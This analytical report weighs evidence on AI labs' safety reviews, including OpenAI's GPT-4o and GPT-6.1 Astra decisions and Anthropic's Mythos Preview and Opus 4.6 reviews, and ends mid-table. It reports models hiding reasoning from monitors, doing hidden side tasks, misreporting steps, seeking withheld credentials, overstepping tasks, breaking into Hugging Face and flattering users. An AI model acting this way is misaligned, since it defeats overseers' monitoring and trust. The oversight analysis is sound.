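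Most of the witnesses against Altman had some reason to resent or compete with him. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when he returned, and Murati now runs a rival company. But Murati and Sutskever had also signed the 2023 staff letter demanding his reinstatement, and Murati testified that his firing had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Their past support for Altman makes their criticism more believable than a lifelong opponent's would be. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reproduces a reporter's notes of Murati's testimony, which say that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always".

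In 2023 Sutskever wrote the directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and he later confirmed under oath in court that he wrote it. His testimony establishes that he made the accusations at the time and did not invent them for the trial, but not that each one is true.

On 18 May an advisory jury, whose findings the judge could accept or reject, deliberated for about 90 minutes and found that Musk had sued too late. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding. Musk said he would appeal and complained that the court had "never actually ruled on the merits" (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). He was right about that. The court made no finding on whether Altman misled Murati or the directors, so OpenAI's victory neither discredits nor confirms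 the testimony.

| Claim | What it rests on | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three features when it had approved one | Insiders' accounts to Hagey, including an account of documents that Toner requested | The safety board's dated approvals |
| Microsoft used GPT-4 in India before the review | Microsoft's own confirmation of the test, and Campbell on oath about the missing review | Little doubt remains |
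| Altman knew about the Indian test when he briefed the directors | Inference from press accounts by insiders, some of them unnamed | Messages that reached him before the meeting |
| Altman misreported legal advice about a new model | Murati on oath | Kwon on oath, or the written advice |
| Altman lied habitually | Sutskever's memo, which he confirmed on oath that he wrote | Records of each episode in the memo |

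### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI tested GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024, but members of its safety team told The Washington Post that they had felt pressure to rush the tests meant to prevent catastrophic harm so that the company could meet its launch date. The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI had squeezed the testing into a single week. Futurism's account of the story quotes an unnamed person as saying that the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and that "we basically failed at the process."

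OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for employees. An unnamed member of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, said that dry runs beforehand had left enough time to complete the tests, but conceded that the testing had been "squeezed" and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

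The launch party is the most memorable detail but the weakest evidence, because even a company fully prepared to cancel a launch over a bad result would have to book a venue in advance. A party is somewhat more likely if everyone treats the launch as certain, but it would be ordinary either way. It would be much stronger evidence if someone had cited the party arrangements as a reason not to delay.

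The dry runs are a reasonable answer to part of the complaint. A team that has rehearsed its tests doesn't lose days to broken software or arguments about method, and a week may be plenty if the final model behaves as expected. Rehearsal helps less when the model does something surprising, because the team can't start investigating until the result appears. A "deep dive" of the kind OpenAI's later framework allows would hardly fit into the rest of the week.

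The two unnamed insiders agree on more than the headlines suggest, as both describe a compressed schedule that the people doing the work disliked. The preparedness team member had an interest in defending the team's tests, which makes the admission of time pressure more credible. The insiders disagree about whether the time was sufficient, and that depends on what the reviewers would have done on the sixth day with a result they didn't understand. If they could have postponed the launch, the approval was still a genuine assessment, even though the short schedule strained staff.

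Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control AI more capable than humans, resigned in the same month and criticised OpenAI under his own name. Fortune (2024) reports his complaint that management did not intend to give his team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. His complaint bears on later reviews because a reviewer can't weigh evidence that nobody had the staff or computing power to produce, though he did not accuse anyone of approving an unsafe model.

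### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months. Some testers had less than a week for the reasoning model o3, while testers of GPT-4 had six months. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests.

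OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This resembles the defence of the GPT-4o schedule and has the same strength and weakness. Software can run thousands of known questions overnight, so a fall from months to days doesn't mean that testers did proportionally less. But automated tests are designed to detect dangers that somebody has already thought of. If the tester's recollection is right, testing GPT-4 for days rather than months would have missed some of what the longer schedule found, unless the new tests covered it.

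The length of a testing period is a poor measure on its own, because a long evaluation doesn't protect people who receive the model before it ends. GPT-4 had six months of testing, but Microsoft gave it to users in India before the safety board had reviewed it.

### Fear inside OpenAI and Anthropic

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, is based on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew of internal debates at the two companies. According to the report, many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful models they had built. The debate had moved on to whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would choose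 profits over safety, and several employees felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

Researchers have long monitored models by having them write out their reasoning step by step. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" that satisfied the people monitoring them. A reviewer who relied on this written reasoning could make an honest mistake, and a later deadline would prevent this only if the reviewer used the extra time to find another way of checking.

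An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model isn't safe merely because it stays in-house, and that the company was prepared to delay its work or withhold models at its own expense. The spokesperson also pointed to a recent model whose early training Anthropic had delayed for more security work. The delay is more useful than the promise because it is a past decision that someone could check. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* points out that Mills reports no answer from the executives themselves to the fear that they would put profits first.

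The report is good evidence that serious alarm exists in both companies. More than two dozen people is a large number for a story of this kind, and some of the alarm is public. Anthropic's alignment lead had posted in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, quoting an essay by the company's chief executive. Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. So the executives accused of complacency were voicing some of the same fears, though it is easier for them to praise limits on the whole industry than to refuse a launch at their own company.

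The report is much weaker as evidence about sign-offs. Mills does not identify a release that a reviewer approved against their own judgement, or one that executives pushed through over an objection. The sources talked mainly about unreleased models and what executives might do with them. Employees' fears could be well founded even if every past approval was sound. The sources also aren't independent in the way separate test results are, because colleagues discuss their worries and one source may introduce a reporter to the next.

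### How often, and whether it mattered

People inside a company are well placed to report what they saw and heard. Murati knew what Altman had told her, and the GPT-4o testers knew how many days they had and whether they felt rushed. Accounts like these can establish that a company pressured its reviewers or skipped a step, and one credible witness is enough to disprove a claim that every model went through review.

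Insider accounts can't establish how common flawed safety reviews are. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has made 40 release decisions and the press has reported on two flawed reviews. If half of all flawed reviews reach a reporter, there were probably about four, or one decision in ten. If only one in ten does, there were about 20, or half of all decisions. Nobody knows what share actually reaches a reporter. Satisfied reviewers have no complaint to take to a journalist, while exit agreements and fear of retaliation keep some dissatisfied ones quiet. The number of public complaints can therefore make flawed reviews seem more or less common than they are.

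These accounts also give little evidence of how a proper review would have ended. Campbell's testimony suggests that a review of the Indian test might have changed nothing, but she was giving her own view of the risk, not the safety board's. Murati's case could be more informative, because the model she described did go to the safety board. If the board's members demanded a new safeguard, users would have had less protection if Murati had believed Altman's version of the legal advice. If they approved the model unchanged, the attempt to skip them would still have breached procedure but would not have affected that release.

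Complaints about time have the same gap. Testers who say they needed another month are usually right that they would have learned more, but few can say what they would have found. The most informative insider would be someone who saw a bad result come in shortly before a launch and could describe what happened next. Reporters could ask their sources for such a case, including the date of the result and the names of those who received it. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK. Congress could ask those employees about such a case under oath at a hearing and demand the records that would confirm their answers.

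## What companies' own records of release decisions show

AI companies publish some records of their release decisions, which Congress could use as a starting point. These records contain dates, test results and reasons that few anonymous sources could supply, but each company chooses what to include. A company is unlikely to invent an embarrassing admission, but it can leave out a worse one, and outsiders can't count the decisions it never wrote up.

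### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong, so they changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of how the update got through review.

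The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's account describes four kinds of review for a new version of the model:

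| Stage | What it measured | What OpenAI reports about the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results "generally looked good" |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff, known as "vibe checks" | Whether the model feels helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's published principles | Some testers disliked the new tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off |
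| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user, plus answers about suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | The users seemed to like it |

For models that may be at the frontier of ability, OpenAI also tests for catastrophic risks and has experts attack the model. It doesn't say whether it did so for this update.

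At OpenAI, only the safety tests were "blocking", meaning that a bad result would stop a launch. The company also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

The user trial was less reassuring than it seemed, because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used to help train it. A model that has learned to please users will do well on such a test even if it pleases them by flattery. The expert testers were better placed to notice the flattery, but none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of their remarks, but launched it because the trial had gone well, a decision it now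 says was "the wrong call".

### Whether unease justifies a veto

The launch best fits the failure in which careful reviewers answer too narrow a question. The formal tests measured whether a malicious user could get dangerous help and whether ordinary users liked the model. Nobody was required to check whether it would tell distressed people whatever they wanted to hear.

The launch also came close to an override. OpenAI reports that testers were uneasy, but not that any of them asked it to hold the update back, so there was no reported objection to override. The testers' original notes would show whether any of them wrote something stronger than "slightly off."

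OpenAI's decision has a reasonable defence. A company that cancels a launch whenever a tester feels uneasy will cancel many good ones, and a reviewer who can't name a fault gives the developers nothing to fix. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about six of those and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Only 18% of the testers' warnings would concern faulty updates, and a strict veto would block 27 sound updates to stop six bad ones. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so its later judgement that they "were hinting at something important" may partly reflect hindsight.

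This defence works against an automatic veto, but OpenAI could also have paused the release. Even in the invented example, testers' unease raises the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 18%. That would justify spending a few days collecting the conversations that had bothered them and building a test from those. Users already had a working model, so the wait would have done them little harm. OpenAI also employed these testers to catch what the automated tests and user trials might miss, which they can't do if their warnings count only when those other tests confirm them.

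OpenAI promised to treat deception, made-up facts, and problems with reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or a tester's impression, and even if user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. Outsiders can check part of this promise. If OpenAI later stopped a launch over a model's behaviour, that would suggest the new rule had some force.

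The account is frank, but OpenAI was explaining a failure that users had already seen. The company might never have publicly explained an update with a subtler fault. It also did not say who made the decision or how many testers had been uneasy.

### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview discloses an internal decision to delay wider staff use of the model. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview was so much more capable than earlier models that the company worried it might damage internal systems. For 24 hours, Anthropic therefore gave access only to a small group of testers and kept the model out of tools such as Claude Code, in which a model acts on a computer.

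Specialists in security, in the model's behaviour and in its internal workings ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Some used automated conversations to try to provoke bad behaviour, including from a version of the model they had altered to make it less likely to suspect a test. Others checked whether the model could evade monitoring or deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. The team also replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal the company's master cryptographic keys or its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The team then wrote a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block.

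The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model had refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. But the team also reported that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it had not, and it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs to hard mathematical problems.

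The worst behaviour emerged only after staff began using the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When one researcher asked the model to stop a single test job, it took down everyone else's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it posted internal technical material publicly against the user's wishes. Early versions also searched computer memory for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and in rare cases tried to hide a rule violation. Anthropic acknowledges that when it first gave these versions to staff, it was "not aware of the level of risk" they posed.

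In a retrospective, Anthropic identified several weaknesses in the review. The team had not rehearsed its tests on an earlier version. Its automated tester struggled to imitate the long working sessions that most worried the company, and a small group of users could not produce the variety of situations that arise in ordinary work. The 24-hour limit also encouraged the team to focus on the most blatant failures.

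Rarity made the task harder still. Anthropic puts attempts to conceal violations at fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At exactly that rate, a team that examined 10,000 interactions would have a 9.5% chance of seeing even one case. It would need about 300,000 to have a 95% chance, and it would still have to recognise the case when it appeared. (The 10,000 is an invented figure for illustration.)

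This looks more like an honest mistake than an automatic approval. The team tested for serious failures, reported unfavourable results, and worked while a real block was in place, but its deadline limited what it could find. Leadership lifted the block despite the fabricated steps and the hidden side tasks, so it is unclear how bad the results would have had to be for leadership to keep it. A list of disqualifying results, written before the 24 hours began, would be much better evidence of a genuine assessment than the favourable recommendation. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

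### Judgement in place of test scores

Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied more on trends in performance, which are noisy and describe the past, and on reports from staff who used the model, including a small internal survey. Anthropic called such reports "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

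A sign-off is harder to check when it rests on specialists' judgment. An outsider can compare a published score with a limit the company set in advance. But when specialists conclude from experience that a model isn't yet dangerous, honest reviewers may disagree, and a reviewer who wants to please a manager can lean toward approval without falsifying anything. The risk that reviewers will tell managers what they want to hear therefore grows as the tests become less informative.

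In a companion document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not believe these errors posed significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. It had not measured how well its checks on training tasks worked, and knew they had not caught every faulty task in time.

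Anthropic removed some passages from the public version because they might help people misuse AI or would reveal commercial secrets. Its technical employees, including an internal Stress-Testing Team, can read the full text. Some external reviewers will also read it, and Anthropic asks them to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. This makes it harder to use secrecy as an excuse for removing an inconvenient finding, although the public has to trust the reviewers' judgment.

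The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values such reports because they often reveal things that are "rather embarrassing for the labs". He also doubts that a law could define the reports well enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. Both points apply to Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the failures of its own review, which a company that wanted only to look careful would have had little reason to do. But it attributed the worst incidents to early versions and could report in the same document that the final model was much better, which made the admissions less damaging.

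### The 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay with a narrower purpose. AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, and he wants to limit the speed of that cycle. After Anthropic finishes training a model more capable than any before it, the company will wait 14 days before letting that model contribute to work on stronger successors. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment in full. Amodei described the commitment as an experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

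Models that Anthropic has cleared as safe for internal use can still do safety and security research during the pretraining delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The delay also gives human researchers time to study the new model.

The 24-hour review kept Mythos Preview out of most employees' coding tools until a team had made a recommendation and leadership had accepted it. The new wait is 14 times as long, but it restricts only one kind of work. It is not a sign-off, because under the commitment it ends after a fixed time whatever researchers find. It gives reviewers time for a genuine assessment, but that assessment would matter only if someone could extend the wait after a bad result.

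Two weeks of review would have helped the Mythos Preview team catch some of what it missed. A team that could examine 10,000 interactions a day would have a 75% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 event in two weeks, compared with 9.5% in one day. It could also rehearse its tests and follow up on odd results. But more time alone would not reproduce the long and varied sessions in which the worst behaviour appeared. To reproduce those, staff would have to use the model for real safety work during the wait, under close monitoring, and Anthropic would have to accept some of the risk that the 24-hour review was meant to exclude.

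Critics have mostly asked whether 14 days is long enough to slow AI development. Amodei himself proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Häggström calculates that 14 days for each of six model generations adds up to only 84 days, and thinks Anthropic should stop altogether. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is less dismissive. His group's model suggests that applying the wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and he sees value in practising the technique. Neither Häggström's estimate nor Lifland's addresses whether reviewers would use the time well.

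Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether Anthropic keeps the promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a programmer, objects that the company itself draws the line between forbidden capability research and permitted safety research. The two can be hard to separate, because a better way of detecting errors in a model's work may also help train a more capable successor. A log of what each team did with the model would let an evaluator check whether the company kept to the line. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices. thezvi doubts that evaluators at the AI companies have received the full, employee-level access that the companies had promised.

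Amodei announced a second delay in the same essay. Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a shift of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's behaviour. He said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original date, but accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale. A prospectus is better evidence than an essay by the same company because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

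### The refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. The model sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

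This refusal is the kind of decision OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update. In April 2025 OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, but in September 2026 findings about deception helped stop a launch. The refusal is therefore some evidence that the promise changed OpenAI's practice, although much else happened in those 17 months.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to go ahead with the launch. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to the "laziness" that makes a model stop early. OpenAI had intended it for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. It gave up the launch just before its annual developer conference, on the day Anthropic released a competing model.

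But releasing the model could also have hurt OpenAI. That summer, its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that a Senate subcommittee planned a hearing on "rogue AI" for the same week. Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. A new product that exceeded its users' instructions would have given the subcommittee and the attorney general another example to cite.

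A hypothetical example shows how much this scrutiny weakens the refusal as evidence. Suppose a company with genuine reviews would refuse a model with these test results 90% of the time, whatever the political climate. A company that cared only about its reputation might refuse the same model 5% of the time in a quiet month, but 60% of the time in the week of a Senate hearing. A refusal would then be 18 times as likely from the first company as from the second in a quiet month, but only 1.5 times as likely in the week of the hearing.

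Enough public pressure could lead a company to refuse a release whatever the tests showed. If OpenAI would have shelved any new model that week, it used the reviewers' findings to explain a decision they did not change. Jain described specific faults and acknowledged what the model did better, which is evidence against this reading. Stronger evidence would be a pass mark that OpenAI had set before the tests and published with the model's results.

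The refusal shows that OpenAI could cancel a planned launch and give safety as the reason, but not that reviewers can stop a launch the chief executive wants. It would be evidence of the reviewers' independence only if the safety staff persuaded reluctant executives, and Jain's explanation leaves open whether they did or whether the executives had already decided to wait.

OpenAI also kept the underlying model and plans to train it further for later versions of GPT-6, so the company gave up a launch date and some months of revenue but not its investment. Jain said that OpenAI holds models it releases to users to a particularly high standard, which implies a lower one for work inside the company. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, and withholding a model from customers does little to reduce the danger from such tests. OpenAI had addressed that danger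 separately by pausing training and testing that involved tools for its most capable systems.

Anthropic decided in April, before the attack on Hugging Face, to keep Mythos Preview from general release. It faced less public pressure to refuse then, so the decision is stronger evidence that the company will act on bad news about a model. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back until June. That is the company's own estimate, and a firm can also gain customers and admirers by announcing that its model is too powerful to sell.

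### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. The company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already done safety testing and adversarial red teaming, and that a card would follow. It published a short one in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

The delay left outsiders unable to examine Google's reasons when they most needed to, but it didn't prove that Google had skipped its review. Suppose a company properly reviews nine models in ten, and publishes a card on time for 70% of the models it has reviewed and 20% of those it hasn't. When a card is missing on release day, the chance that the company skipped the review rises from 10% to 23%. An outsider should be more worried, but the company probably still reviewed the model.

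The card Google eventually published also couldn't show whether the safety tests were finished before the release, because a company can run tests afterward and still describe them accurately. Google could have removed most of the doubt on release day by publishing the dates the tests finished and the name of the person who approved the launch. Neither detail would have helped a competitor copy the model.

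## The staff survey behind the release of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model was close to a capability threshold, and the system card shows their first answers next to the rather different count that Anthropic relied on. Companies usually publish test results and a conclusion without saying what individual employees thought. An outside organisation later examined the questionnaire, and its review and the system card together show how the staff's divided opinions became unanimous.

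### Why the tests no longer settled the question

The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic (L4). Anthropic treats reaching it as an early warning that AI could speed up its own development until existing ways of assessing risk stop working. A model that can do most of an L4's short tasks doesn't meet the threshold, because an L4 also has to run long and ill-defined projects.

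Anthropic had built automated tests to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. A model that fails them clearly can't replace a researcher, but one that passes may or may not be able to. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test, the model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard tools and 427-fold with an experimental set. On a suite of small research projects it scored 0.612, just above the 0.6 limit below which Anthropic would have felt confident ruling the threshold out. It fell short on some tests, such as one that required it to write a compiler, where it passed 66% of the harder checks against a limit of 90%.

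Anthropic also disclosed that the staff who ran these tests had used Opus 4.6 itself to debug them and analyse the results "under time pressure". It warned that teams in this position may accept code they don't fully understand, but saw no significant risk in the case of Opus 4.6.

Most of the tests were no longer informative, and Anthropic wrote that its decision rested "primarily" on the staff survey. It also reviewed how employees used the model and found a significant number of real tasks that the model had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Even so, the company called the rule-out more tenuous than for any earlier model.

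An alarming survey might have delayed the release of Opus 4.6 until Anthropic had documented the model's risks, but it wouldn't have blocked the release. Crossing the threshold would have required two safeguards. Opus 4.6 already had the first, which was a level of security. The second was a written case identifying the main risks from a model that pursues goals of its own, and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic chose to write a document of this kind anyway, because it was unsure that the model was below the threshold, and published it on 10 February, after the launch. METR (2026) reviewed the document in March and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident.

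### Five answers out of sixteen

Anthropic asked each respondent whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 in their own area within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the alarming answers. It reported that all of them had either been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. The system card gives the result as 0 of 16.

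Anthropic went back to the five respondents because several of them had contradicted themselves. They had said the model could take over a researcher's job, but some had said elsewhere in the survey that it probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had barely made them more productive. A careful analyst would want to ask about the contradiction, and ignoring it would have left a misleading number in the record.

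This reason applies to "several" of the five, but Anthropic contacted all five. It reports no similar check on the other eleven. Some respondents commented that the model had enough "raw power" for L4 work and, with some guidance, sometimes finished an L4's week-long task in under a day. If any of them also ticked "unlikely", Anthropic should have checked their answers too. They may have had good reasons for that answer, such as the model's poor judgement or its trouble keeping track of a large codebase, both of which staff mentioned.

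If all five alarming answers came from misreading or haste, then almost a third of the respondents had not given their considered view, and it would be odd if the other eleven had all understood the question perfectly. Someone who pictured an easier threshold and still said "unlikely" would say the same about the real one. But a respondent who pictured a harder threshold, such as replacing a senior researcher, could have said "unlikely" by mistake. Reflection can also make people more impressed by a model, not only less.

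Critics were harsher when the system card appeared. They suspected that the follow-up had only reminded five employees how much depended on their not saying yes. They also objected to the 50% line, arguing that a company can't rule something out by showing only that it is unlikely, and they asked how many alarming answers would have changed Anthropic's decision. Anthropic had set no number in advance and said only that it would expect a model over the threshold to get "many" affirmative answers across most or all areas of its work. One of these critics still thought Anthropic was right to release the model.

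The choice of respondents is easier to defend. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, while this one deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure teams. Heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, which would exaggerate the danger, but people who have spent little time with a model can't know what it could do for an expert user. Anthropic acknowledged both problems. The change probably made the results somewhat less alarming, since respondents' estimates of their own productivity gains (a median of 100%, or twice the output) were lower than in the earlier surveys.

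### What METR found in the questionnaire

METR saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations while reviewing the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic used the survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. In findings published on 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

METR published two versions of its review. The original, which METR recommends that readers use, covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. The other, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make and lists the objections METR dropped as a result. METR rated an objection "significant" if it introduced meaningful uncertainty without overturning the report's conclusion, and "minor" if it was very unlikely to change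 that conclusion. It rated none "critical".

| METR's objection to the survey or to how Anthropic reported it | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as any chance under 50% | Significant |
| Employees may be poor judges of what AI does for their work | Significant |
| One respondent never directly answered the key question, and Anthropic counted a "no" | Significant |
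| The title and wording could steer employees towards reassuring answers | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| The Risk Report left out that the tooling improvements were to be "modest" | Minor |

The survey's most serious flaw is its coarse scale. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance of the model reaching the threshold at 40%, each would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody thought the model would probably reach it. A company that knew of a 40% chance would hardly call the risk very low. The same 16 answers could also have come from people who put the chance at 1%, and the published count doesn't distinguish the two cases.

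The missing answer is that of one of the five people Anthropic contacted. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" the first time. If so, that would be a good reason to discard the first answer, but not to record the opposite one. On METR's reading, the accurate result was that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. By that count the result was not unanimous, and the person who did not directly answer was one of those who had raised concerns.

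METR's criticism of the wording was fairly mild. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the level of protection at issue, and its opening line described it as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. METR didn't think it inappropriate to mention the purpose, but found it plausible that doing so made reassuring answers somewhat more likely. The label above the key question was more leading, because it referred to abilities that an L4 would have and "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee who reads this learns what the company expects before giving an opinion, which is a strong hint in Prendergast's model, described earlier, of workers who report what their manager believes.

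If Anthropic had picked the 16 respondents at random and none of them held the alarming view, as many as 17% of the whole technical staff could still hold it. At that level, a random sample of 16 would include nobody with the view about one time in twenty. But whether the model can do an L4's job is a question of fact, which a majority can't settle, and one engineer who has seen the experimental tools in use may know more about it than fifteen colleagues who haven't.

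METR doubted employees' judgement because of its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. Unlike the leading label, this problem could skew the results either way, since people who misjudge how much a model helps them might overrate or underrate it. METR was especially sceptical that employees could forecast the best performance anyone might get out of a model they had barely used.

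Two of METR's objections went beyond the survey. Anthropic had ruled out only full automation, but METR pointed out that a model that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results could greatly speed up AI progress even if humans still set the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated earlier than other dangerous fields. METR thought this likely but wanted an argument for it.

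METR's review also supports Anthropic on several points. METR had no reason to expect that the conversations with the five had put strong pressure on them, though it had received only summaries of them. It found that unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, made the risk look lower. It also agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

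It reached that agreement by another route. METR said that on the evidence in the original report alone it would probably have disagreed. What persuaded it were the results of its own evaluations, and the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The months of public use didn't exist in February, so they couldn't have informed the people who approved the release. They make it likely that the approval was correct, which is a separate matter from whether the survey gave good grounds for it. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that allowed Anthropic to block publication, so it is also worth something that such a critical review appeared.)

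### What rechecking one side does to a count

METR rated the one-sided follow-up as minor, which may seem lenient given how much attention the follow-up drew. An example with invented numbers shows when that rating is right.

Suppose that 4 of 16 employees truly hold the alarming view and 12 don't. Each has a 10% chance of giving the opposite of their real opinion, because they misread the question or clicked too fast. The expected number of alarming answers is then

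4 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.1 = 3.6 + 1.2 = 4.8.

That is close to the five that Anthropic got. If the company then calls only the people who gave those answers, and the calls correct every mistake among them, the 1.2 mistaken alarms disappear and 3.6 remain. The company still misses the average of 0.4 people who meant to give an alarming answer but ticked the wrong box, because it doesn't call them. If half of the sincere respondents also back down when a colleague asks whether they really meant it, 1.8 alarming answers remain.

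| What the company does | Expected alarming answers |
|---|---|
| Takes the first answers as they stand | 4.8 |
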